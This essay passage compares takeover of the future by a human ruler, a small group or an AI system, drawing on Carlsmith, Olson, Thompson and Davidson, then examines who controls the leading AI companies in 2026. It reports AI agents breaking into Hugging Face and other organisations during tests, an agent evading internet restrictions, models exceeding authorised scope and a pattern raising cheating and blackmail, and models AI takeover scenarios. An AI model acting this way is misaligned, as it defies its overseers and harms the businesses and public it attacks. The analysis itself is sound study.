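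Carlsmith concludes that a person can't forever try to approximate the self he would become under ideal conditions, and has to create himself, often here and now. The advisers could still tell the ruler that a plan wouldn't achieve what he wanted, or show him what each of his possible wiser selves would say, but he would have to decide how much authority to give them.

### Small differences between people

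The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that human values are fragile, meaning that a powerful AI that pursued a slightly wrong version of them would produce a nearly worthless future. If its makers forgot boredom, for example, it might replay one ideal experience forever. The usual extreme case is a "paperclipper", an imaginary AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips.

The argument relies on the fact that two goals can lead to the same actions in every familiar case but to different actions in extreme ones. The blogger Scott Alexander compares this to the trains of the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it makes no difference which line you take, but after that the lines split, and one ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

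Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, points out that this argument applies to humans as well as machines. Some of his friends would be happy with a perfect experience repeated forever, which by Yudkowsky's standards would destroy nearly all value. Classical utilitarians have much in common today with negative utilitarians, who care about reducing suffering but not about adding happiness. But if each group had a universe to itself, the classical utilitarians would fill theirs with bliss and the negative utilitarians would leave theirs empty. Anyone who fears small errors in an AI's values should therefore also fear small differences between humans' values, and even the slight changes that reading a book might make to their own.

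One answer is that humans would converge if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

The argument succeeds as a demand for consistency, because anyone who uses a completely general claim about small differences to condemn AI systems needs a reason to exempt humans. It doesn't show that humans and AI systems are equally dangerous, because humans differ from one another less than they may differ from an AI. Carlsmith himself thinks that very many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, from later the same year, he guesses that slightly different versions of one person would often reach the same values.

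A better reason for exempting humans, from one of his readers, is that what people want often refers to what other people want. A ruler who wants his subjects to have whatever they want doesn't need to share their tastes, so small differences between his tastes and theirs do no harm. But he would have to still have this wish after reflection, and it protects only those he counts as subjects, which might not include digital workers. An AI could also have such a wish, and then small errors in the rest of its values would matter less too.

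The premise about fragility may be too strong. The researcher Katja Grace observes that a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet AI systems that learn to draw faces almost never leave out the nose. If AI systems learn values in the same way, they may not leave out something as important as boredom. However, people can check a drawing of a face much more easily than a plan for a galaxy.

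Taken to its conclusion, the argument seems to imply that everyone should seize power, since nobody else can be trusted with it. Carlsmith instead thinks the problem concerns the balance of power as well as values. People with different values have managed to live together partly because none of them had total power.

Forethought uses arithmetic to argue against seizing power. Suppose that nobody's values converge, that you hold a billionth of all power, and that the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if you held all power. If you became a hundred times more powerful, you might raise that to a millionth. But if humans, aliens and AI systems would often converge under good conditions, the future is already worth far more, and you could probably add more than a millionth by improving those conditions. The comparison favours cooperation unless you are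 nearly certain that convergence won't happen, or you already have close to absolute power.

### MacAskill's revised estimate

In his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. Some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* moved him closer to 10 per cent. After analysing them in more depth, he settled on 5 to 10 per cent.

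This figure is an average over many possible futures, so a 7 per cent chance of the best future and a 93 per cent chance of a worthless one would give the same result as a certain future worth 7 per cent of the best. Little of the increase comes from confidence in rulers. Forethought still thinks it unlikely that most people would converge on the right values and act on them. It has more hope that a minority would do so and then trade with everyone else. A sole ruler would have nobody to trade with, so he would have to belong to that minority himself.

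MacAskill's figure and Herd's 90 to 99 per cent measure different things, so they need not conflict. Herd calls an outcome good if the beings living in it, and many thoughtful people today, would strongly approve of it. If a ruler turned one galaxy into a paradise and left the rest of Ord's 20 billion empty, Herd could reasonably call that outcome good, although on the total view the ruler would have achieved about one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

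## A small group or an AI system that seizes control

Herd's ruler was a fairly ordinary person who happened to hold all the power. Most people who have held great power sought it and needed many others to help them keep it. AI could remove that need, and an AI system could also take power for itself.

### Why rulers have needed other people

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let very few people take control of a country by replacing the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation rulers have needed. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall and workers can strike, but obedient AI systems in their jobs would not resist in these ways.

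Refusals of this kind have probably restrained rulers more than popular anger has. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Mancur Olson (1993) argued that people don't overthrow a dictator just because they would all be better off without him. Each rebel takes the full risk but, in a country of a million people, gets about a millionth of the benefit. Resolute dictators from the pharaohs to Saddam Hussein therefore survived while their subjects suffered terribly, and when one fell, another often took his place. Olson thought democracy emerges on its own mainly where no leader is strong enough to defeat the others, as in England after the civil wars of the seventeenth century. If one group had highly capable AI systems and its rivals did not, it could become strong enough to defeat them.

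### A bandit who no longer needs his victims

Olson's theory also explains why selfish rulers have done their subjects some good. Warlords controlled much of China in the 1920s, taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, defeated the army of a roving bandit called White Wolf, and most people in his territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits. Olson calls a ruler like Feng a "stationary bandit". A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since he won't be back to collect it. A stationary bandit wants to tax his victims again next year, so he leaves them enough to make work worthwhile and protects them from other thieves.

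How much a ruler does for the people he rules depends on his share of what they produce. If he collects a third of any rise in national income, he gains from a public good as long as it adds more than three times its cost. Suppose a school costs 1 million and its pupils later produce an extra 6 million. He receives 2 million of that, so he builds the school. If machines do nearly all the work and the same school adds only 60,000 to output, he receives 20,000 and doesn't build it. He will still pay for power stations and ports, which the machines need, and he may fight epidemics because he could catch the disease himself.

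A larger ruling group could lose its restraint in the same way. Olson reasoned that a selfish majority would tax more lightly than a dictator, because its members also earn money in the market and heavy taxes reduce what they earn. If they lived on wages and machines took their jobs, they would lose that reason for moderation, unless they owned a large share of the machines.

Olson says that hunter-gatherers had little reason to conquer another tribe, because its people had nothing worth taking. They had little or no reason to keep slaves either, because a captive couldn't produce enough beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile. Subjects who produce nothing of value might therefore be safer from exploitation, as Herd suggested when he said that Leopold II wanted rubber. But hunter-gatherers could leave their neighbours alone, whereas an AI-equipped ruler might have other plans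 for the land and energy his subjects use.

He might well want it, since Olson says the great costs of dictators come less from palaces than from their appetite for armies, prestige and territory. Satisfying the Soviet Union's rulers took a large part of its output. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. If Cowen is right, even when rulers needed productive subjects, that need protected the subjects only weakly.

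### Would a patient AI keep people working?

The same reasoning may apply to an AI system that rules in its own interest. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) imagines a system that is far more capable than any human, does not care about human welfare, and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc. Thompson asks when the system would rather trade with them than rob them, and weakens their position at each step.

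If people can still punish theft at an acceptable cost, the system buys its zinc. If it is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby, people can move some of their production to a rival's territory, so it takes less than it could in order to keep them. If it has no rivals, it behaves like Olson's stationary bandit. Let S be what it gets in the first year by taking everything, s what it gets in each later year from people who have lost their reason to produce, and T what it gets every year from a moderate tax. Let δ be the value it places today on one unit of zinc a year from now. Thompson shows that it prefers to tax if

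δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With S at 100, s at 20 and T at 60, the system taxes if δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects it to be much more patient than that, because a digital mind with backup copies has no natural lifespan. By the same logic, he expects a patient slave owner to provide food, medical care and schooling if these make the slaves more productive.

In the last step, the system has only one chance to take anything. People can then produce just enough for themselves and refuse to make more unless the system pays in advance, since it can't steal zinc that nobody has produced. Thompson borrows this idea from research on traders who dealt with bandits in precolonial Africa. He concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can't punish the system, they have nowhere to go, and the system is impatient.

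All of this depends on human work being worth having. Thompson defends that assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. The system might be better than people at making zinc and still leave it to them, because designing starships is a more valuable use of its capacity. This works if that capacity is scarce. But a system that can build more machines and copy itself onto them may first run short of the land, metal and energy that people also use.

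The model has no option of replacing people, and adding one changes the result. Suppose that clearing them off their land and installing machines costs 200 units once, and that the machines then yield 70 units a year, 10 more than the tax. The extra 10 units a year are worth 10/(1 − δ) in total, so replacement pays if

10/(1 − δ) > 200

which means any δ above 0.95. With δ below 0.5 the system would take everything at once, between 0.5 and 0.95 it would keep taxing people, and above 0.95 it would replace them. Patience protects people in Thompson's model only because machines can't take over the production of zinc.

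Thompson briefly considers a system that needs nothing from people and harms them only through side effects such as pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer it.

If AI does the work, neither a human ruler nor an AI system has much selfish reason to look after anyone else, so people's treatment depends on what else the ruler or the system wants. The human ruler has one advantage, since even slight goodwill could be enough for him to keep everyone comfortable.

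### People and AI systems as they usually behave

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a note he calls rough, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that a person who used AI to take over the world would be worse than an AI system that took over for itself.

Davidson says that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and that people still profit from behaving badly when nobody is watching. AI developers, by contrast, choose which behaviour to reward. They can also watch a system throughout its training and inspect some of its reasoning, which parents and teachers cannot do with a child. He thinks this is why the AI models of early 2025 were kinder, more patient and more honest than most people.

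*Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* gives no measurements, but readers discussing it on the forum LessWrong found some in experiments with older models. In one set of prisoner's dilemma games, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65 per cent of the time and human players about 37 per cent. In a game about giving to others, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate, while groups of GPT-4o agents ended up giving each other nothing. The reader who collected these results guessed that Claude was probably more altruistic than the typical Westerner and that most other models were about the same or slightly worse. He also pointed out that the models had nothing to gain or lose, so being generous required no sacrifice.

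Two findings from 2026 make Davidson's description look too favourable. The model that OpenAI held back did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's desperation pattern made cheating and blackmail more likely. Neither finding shows that a model is selfish or cruel, but they do show that a model can be pleasant in conversation and still behave badly under pressure or when it has more freedom to act. An AI system that had taken over the world would have complete freedom to act.

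Davidson expected some of this. He noted that future systems would get much more of their training from tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing software, and much less from people who reward kindness. Such training could give a system a drive to make steady progress and avoid anything the task doesn't need. Those are good habits in a programmer, but a system that ruled by them might use the galaxies for something of almost no value to anyone. Davidson still expected some kindness to survive, and suggested training such systems in simulated companies with colleagues and customers to treat well.

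### What a takeover would reveal

Davidson points out that a takeover is evidence about whoever carried it out. If an AI system takes control against its makers' wishes, their attempt to train it must have failed at least partly. The relevant comparison is therefore between people and AI systems that have seized power, rather than between the average person and the average AI system.

If AI systems' values vary more than people's, the AI systems that seize power could be worse than the people who do, even if AI systems are better on average. Suppose we score values, with higher scores being better, so that people average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. Assume both sets of scores are normally distributed and that only those who score below −2 would seize power. About 2 per cent of people and 16 per cent of AI systems score below −2.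 Within those groups, the people average −2.4 and the AI systems −3.6.

Davidson illustrates this point with a graph, then says the graph is not quite right. Willingness to seize power depends partly on how bad one's goals are, but he thinks it depends more on whether one respects other people's laws, property and freedom. Someone with excellent goals but no such respect would also want to take over to achieve them. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. A takeover by an AI would show that training for corrigibility had failed, but training for good values might have gone better.

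The next table uses the same made-up scores and proportions who seize power, and varies only how strongly willingness to seize power correlates with bad values.

| Correlation between bad values and seizing power | Average person who seizes power | Average AI system that seizes power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | −3.6 |
| 0.5 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| 0.25 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

If bad values are the whole reason for seizing power, the AI system is clearly worse. At a correlation of 0.5 the two are about equal, and below that the AI system is better. The correlation could also differ between people and AI systems. Davidson thinks a takeover is only moderate evidence about an AI system's values, but suspects that the people who would seize power have especially bad values. With a correlation of 0.8 for people and 0.4 for AI systems, the person scores −1.9 and the system −0.8.

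These invented scores illustrate what the disagreement is about but aren't evidence for either side. One of Davidson's readers thought his arguments, taken together, favoured the human. Another said he was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, because difficulty would make an AI takeover more likely and the values behind it worse. A third noted that people who work on alignment mostly affect the cases where it barely succeeds or barely fails, and a system that barely fails may have kept some human values.

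### Strange goals

The reply that human values vary less than the possible values of AI systems is a strong one. Nearly everyone likes friendship, games, food and being loved, so even a bad ruler would probably want some worthwhile things, whereas an AI system might want something no human has ever cared about.

Davidson doubts this because he thinks people and AI systems divide the world into much the same concepts, so an AI system would probably want something people can recognise and broadly approve of. His critics answer that neural networks often learn goals their trainers didn't intend. For example, researchers training a network to recognise tumours found that it had learned to recognise rulers instead. They could identify and describe the mistake in this simple case, but one critic expects that to become harder as systems become more complex. He admits he has no strong evidence for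 this.

Even if Davidson is right about concepts, a recognisable goal can still be worthless. We understand what it means to want as many passed software tests as possible, but an AI system with that goal could fill a billion galaxies with passed tests without making anyone better off.

An AI takeover is also more likely than a human one to kill everyone, according to one critic, because almost no competent person wants humanity to become extinct. Another reader replied that nobody has ever had enough power to test this, and that conquerors have spared people partly because they needed them. In this reader's view, a Hitler who could replace anyone with an AI system he liked better might kill more than 95 per cent of humanity and leave the rest powerless. The critic thought that most of what people want beyond food and shelter involves other people, such as being loved or feared, and that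 AI substitutes wouldn't satisfy those wants. The reader predicted that AI companions would be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than human ones.

The critic's best point is that a dictator who leaves some people alive leaves some chance of a better world later, while extinction leaves none. That chance is small but not zero if the dictator has made his regime permanent.

Davidson also expects an AI system that seizes power to be extremely clever, and therefore less likely than a human ruler to mishandle a threat or allow some dangerous invention to destroy everything. He considers this very important. But he admits that a human ruler who took AI advice could do equally well, so the argument counts only against rulers who ignore such advice.

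A takeover by a small group may also be a takeover by an AI system. According to a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust the AI systems and can't easily use other people to control them. If those systems have goals of their own, whoever used them may have taken power on their behalf.

### The kind of person who seizes power

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) describes the people who worry Davidson most. It defines malevolent people as the few with very high levels of at least some of the traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (deceiving and manipulating others for gain), narcissism, psychopathy (callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt) and sadism. Most people have slight tendencies like these. Many, for example, enjoy seeing a politician they dislike embarrassed.

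Narcissists and Machiavellians often crave power, and their traits may help them get it. Malevolent people could therefore be common among those who seize power, even if they are rare in the population. If one person in a hundred is malevolent, and such a person is 50 times as likely as anyone else to take over a country, about a third of the people who do so will be malevolent.

It would be hard to keep psychopaths out of power. Psychologists have mostly studied those in prison, who tend to be the impulsive ones. Someone who is equally callous but has good self-control may never see a therapist or appear in court, and he can lie on a personality test. Many dictators presented themselves as selfless servants of their people, often successfully.

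Althaus and Baumann admit that much of their evidence is weak. Historians may look harder for malevolence in leaders who did great harm than in those who did good. Political instability and extreme ideologies may explain more of the harm than personality does. Some autocrats, including Marcus Aurelius and Lee Kuan Yew, also governed fairly well. But Davidson's argument requires only that power-seekers are worse than average, and that claim needs much less evidence than the claim that their personalities caused the great atrocities.

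Like Herd, Davidson hopes that such people would behave better once they had nothing to gain from treating others badly. But some people enjoy cruelty for its own sake. Hitler did, and more security and wealth would not have changed that. The men who tried to kill him in 1944 died slowly, hanging from piano wire, and he had their deaths filmed. According to his minister Albert Speer, he loved the film and had it shown again and again.

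### Why cruelty is worse than indifference

Ideological conviction seems to have caused more of history's worst violence than self-interest has. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanatics as people who are certain they are right, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. It attributes 69 per cent of deaths from mass violence since 1800, about 174 million, to fanatics and 16 per cent to people with other motives.

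These figures depend on the starting date and on many disputable classifications. The Atlantic and Arab slave trades each killed more than 15 million people, mostly before 1800. If the count included them as harm done for profit, the share of deaths without a fanatical motive would rise from 16 to about 25 per cent. About three quarters of the deaths would still have had a fanatical motive.

What people want for its own sake will probably matter more as technology improves. Most early deaths today come from disease, accidents and other things that nobody intended, and a civilisation with advanced AI could prevent nearly all of them. More of the remaining suffering would then be suffering that somebody wanted, or at least didn't mind.

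A surprising number of people say they want others to suffer forever. The essay reports a survey of 1,084 people in six countries. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 per cent agreed that we should create hell if it didn't exist, said that evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 per cent gave all three answers. Many of these people might hesitate if they could actually create hell. But they gave consistent answers to several questions, which makes it less likely that they were just careless.

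A ruler would need almost none of his resources to carry out such a wish. One per cent of humanity is 80 million people. If each needed 100 watts, roughly the power a human body uses, together they would need 8 billion watts, about one part in 5 × 10^36 of the starlight in Ord's affectable universe. A very rich owner who cared only slightly about strangers might still help them, because it would take so little of his wealth. By the same reasoning, a slight wish to see enemies suffer could be enough to create a hell, and a ruler who saw that hell as just punishment might want it to grow with the number of sinners.

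An indifferent AI system wouldn't seek to cause suffering, though it could still do so through its workers or by threatening rivals. It might kill everyone and fill the universe with paperclips, which on the total view would lose almost everything of value, but a universe of paperclips contains no suffering. A comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* makes the same point about conquerors who want only power. They have no reason of their own to torture anyone forever, and they can reconsider their aims and make deals. Fanatics, by contrast, regard compromise as betrayal. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* warns that they may also think it morally good to make wrongdoers suffer. They may count anyone outside their faith as a wrongdoer.

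Suppose the paperclip universe scores 0, a tolerable human ruler's universe scores 10, and a universe whose ruler deliberately creates suffering on a vast scale scores −100. If p is the chance that a human who seizes power is of the cruel kind, human takeover is better on average as long as

10(1 − p) > 100p

which means that p must be below one in eleven. If the cruel universe scored only −10, p could be as high as one half, and if it scored −1,000, anything above about 1 per cent would be too much. In the earlier example a third of those who seized power were malevolent, but most of them might want obedience and glory, which are compatible with a universe that is merely wasteful.

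On a person-affecting view, the paperclip universe would score far below 0 because creating it would kill everyone now alive, while rule by a tolerable person who kept them comfortable would be nearly as good as possible. Someone with that view should prefer human takeover to AI takeover unless the ruler is quite likely to be cruel. Someone who thinks mainly about the enormous number of minds that could exist, and who cares more about preventing great suffering than creating great happiness, has much better reason to agree with Davidson.

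## The companies that control the leading AI systems in 2026

The people in charge of today's leading AI companies founded the company, bought shares in it or accepted a seat on its board. Across OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, about two dozen people in total can choose most of their company's directors, and through them its chief executive. These people come closest to being AI controllers, although customers, governments and rival companies limit what they can do.

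### Who can dismiss whom

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, and a nonprofit still controls it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the company that sells ChatGPT, and can replace them at any time. When the two took their present form in October 2025, the Foundation owned 26 per cent of the Group, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. Shareholders don't elect the Foundation's eight directors, who include the chief executive, Sam Altman. Seven of the eight also sat on the Group's board at the time, so they would have had to dismiss themselves or each other to replace it.

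The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs a safety committee. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Delaware's attorney general ensured that this committee can halt a model's release and that the Group's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, which criticizes the restructuring, argues that the mission no longer takes priority over profit in other decisions. It also says the Foundation's power to dismiss directors is not exclusive, whereas Transformer says only the Foundation has that power. If the update is right, someone else could remove a director the Foundation wanted to keep.

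The nonprofit's board used its power once, in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The staff had no formal say, but the company was worth little without them. Soldiers and officials have had the same kind of check on rulers, and the staff's check would weaken in the same way if AI systems did the researchers' work.

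Anthropic divides control between its seven founders and a trust. It listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 with five classes of stock, only one of which the public can buy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders own a company that holds a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. Each founder gets one vote on how to use that share (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

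Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. It has five trustees, who choose their own successors and have no financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), but the directors they elect could outvote his allies on the board.

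The trust has not always had a majority in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong user's description of the company's arrangements before the listing, reports that one of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei could break a tie. The agreement that governs the trust was also still secret.

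Zvi Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's stock-market filing in detail, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' share becomes void, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust becomes much stronger once that share is void.

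The founders of the other three companies control them through shareholder votes, and none of the three has a foundation or trust that can choose the board against the founders' wishes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes at Google's parent, Alphabet, because each of their special shares carries ten votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about three fifths of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't remove him even if they all vote together. Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, which took over xAI in 2026, because he holds most of the votes at SpaceX.

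### What OpenAI's founders feared from one another

OpenAI's founders discussed this problem in 2017 while negotiating over a for-profit company to fund their research. Elon Musk wanted control of the company at first, though he wrote that this would change quickly. Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, replied for himself and another founder, Greg Brockman, that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want such control, but Sutskever thought his conduct in the negotiation showed how much it mattered to him.

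Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, could use AGI to become a dictator. Sutskever wrote in an email that he and Brockman shared this fear, and concluded that it would be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator instead. In the same email he asked Altman why the title of chief executive was so important to him, and how AGI connected to his political goals. Musk replied that he had had enough, and he left the board in early 2018.

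The emails may be evidence that these people cared about the impartial good, since they raised the risk of dictatorship in private. But each of them also stood to gain from keeping control away from the others, and people who seek power usually say they do so because they fear a rival's values. Musk later founded xAI, where he has the kind of control that Sutskever objected to.

The emails became public through a lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity he had funded into a business. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring, and the company completed it that October. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had more effect than the lawsuit on who controls OpenAI. The company's December 2024 proposal would have ended the nonprofit's control, according to Not For Private Gain. After talks with the two attorneys general's offices,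 OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge.

### When purpose and profit pulled apart

All the companies say they have purposes beyond profit. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must legally weigh a stated purpose alongside shareholders' returns. We learn little about how committed a company is to its purpose when pursuing it also makes money, but the two conflicted several times in 2026.

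Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it dropped that pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that if Anthropic paused alone, companies that take fewer precautions would take the lead. A critic could answer that Anthropic will nearly always have a close competitor, so the condition excuses it from pausing precisely when it would lose customers by doing so.

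In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced it had stopped outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and shelved a public release planned for October.

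The pauses are weak evidence about what these companies value, because a purely selfish company might also have paused. No law required the pauses, and each delayed products that customers were waiting for, so the companies may have put safety before revenue. But a company whose software attacks other businesses faces lawsuits, OpenAI already faced a Senate investigation, and a model that goes beyond what its user authorised is a poor product. A better test would be whether a company held back a model that customers loved and regulators accepted, but that it privately thought dangerous.

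Amodei has promised to pass such a test. On the day Anthropic listed, he said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Mowshowitz reads the company's filing from three weeks earlier as making clear that it would not slow frontier AI development on its own. The two statements are compatible if Amodei meant only the time needed to check Anthropic's own models, but that would be a narrower promise than it seems.

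Keeping it could also be very expensive. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy and lease, mostly for computing, at about $895 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, so at that rate the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue. The company has to pay its suppliers even though the founders' votes protect them from impatient shareholders.

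In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The signatories promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor could still tell outsiders things they would not otherwise learn, but the accord gives nobody new the power to dismiss a director or stop a release.

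### Giving away the money and keeping the votes

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares in the company. *Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026) put the value of the pledged shares at $112 billion, based on the offer price. Less than a month earlier, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) had based its figure on the company's last private valuation. Much of the pledge's apparent generosity therefore depends on the share price.

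If they keep the pledge, they will give away a far larger share of their wealth than most very rich people do. Each would have about $4 billion left at the offer price, still more than anyone can easily spend on comfort. There is also some evidence that their interest in charity is long-standing. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan became friends as doctoral students, on a drive they spent discussing which charities could do the most good.

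But Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't decided when or to whom they will give, and most of their shares are locked up for up to a year. KSL quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, as saying that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

The pledge also doesn't require the founders to give up their voting power. According to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, each founder keeps a vote on the special share as long as they hold 2 per cent of the ordinary shares they had at the listing. The founders own about 9 per cent of the company, counting all the shares it may have to issue. If all seven gave away 98 per cent of that, they would own about 0.2 per cent of Anthropic and still have 50.1 per cent of the votes.

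Founders of other companies have made similar promises with similar limits.

| Who | Promise | Control they have without breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders, 2026 | 80% of their Anthropic shares | 50.1% of votes on general matters |
| Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, 2015 | 99% of their Facebook shares over their lives | About three fifths of Meta's votes, held by Zuckerberg |
| Elon Musk, 2012 | The Giving Pledge, at least half his wealth | Most of SpaceX's votes |
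| Sam Altman and Oliver Mulherin, 2024 | The Giving Pledge, at least half their wealth | Altman's place as chief executive and one of the Foundation's eight directors |

In 2016 Facebook proposed a new class of non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his stock and keep control of the company. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan the following year. Control doesn't have to come from shares. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in the company.

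A controller's desire for money may level off while his desire for control keeps growing. He may have a good reason to want control, such as believing that a successor would be less careful. Outsiders can't tell this motive from wanting control for its own sake.

### Whose instructions the models put first

A controller also needs the AI systems to obey him. OpenAI and Anthropic have published long documents that set out whom their models should obey and when they should refuse.

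Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, names three parties whose instructions count: Anthropic, the businesses that build products with Claude, and the people who use them. Claude should trust them in roughly that order, though users keep some protections that businesses can't remove. Claude should consider whether its behaviour could harm Anthropic legally or financially, but should otherwise give the company's interests no special weight when it advises people. It should also doubt unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

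One of the constitution's absolute rules forbids Claude to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, the military or the economy. Anthropic writes that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic asks. It wants Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab needs, able to refuse as soldiers and officials have done. Claude should judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether someone gained it fairly and uses it openly, and whether courts or elections can still check it.

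This protection has two large gaps. First, the constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models, but the company also has specialised models that don't fully fit it. Second, Claude is not allowed to resist retraining. If the company's leadership were engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping, but it should not deceive them or sabotage their work. This rule is sensible because a model that resists its makers whenever it judges them corrupt would be very dangerous if its judgement were wrong. But the rule also lets whoever controls the training remove Claude's refusal to help.

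OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out a stricter chain of command. OpenAI's top-level rules bind everyone, and below them come OpenAI's other instructions, then developers' instructions, then users'. A model may not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of its own. OpenAI also rules out using its models to carry out mass surveillance, persecute people or erode participation in civic life, and says humanity should stay in control of how AI is used. A coup would break several of these rules. However, the principle of human control is more general than Anthropic's, and OpenAI writes the top-level rules itself.

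The evidence on compliance mostly concerns simpler rules. About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to an August 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some of its safeguards switched off, and in 29.2 per cent of runs the model attacked simulated targets outside its task without being asked, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These models failed to stay within limits that their makers wanted. The results don't show whether a model would refuse its makers, which is harder to test because the company whose orders the model would have to refuse also trains it.

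### Buyers and regulators as controllers

Barnett thinks the attention to developers is partly misplaced. He expects many companies to reach AGI gradually, rather than one company building "the first AGI" and imposing its wishes on everyone. He also expects these companies to keep doing what companies usually do, making what customers want within the law. As with benevolent systems, customers would avoid models that served the makers' values instead of the customers' own. He points out that commercial and legal pressures already shaped products such as GPT-4.

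If he is right, the real controllers are the people who pay, and control is spread about as widely as purchasing power. That would be much wider than two dozen people, but far from equal. Anthropic warned investors that it expects to depend on a limited number of customers for the foreseeable future, according to IBTimes Australia. The largest buyers are companies, which have their own boards and major shareholders.

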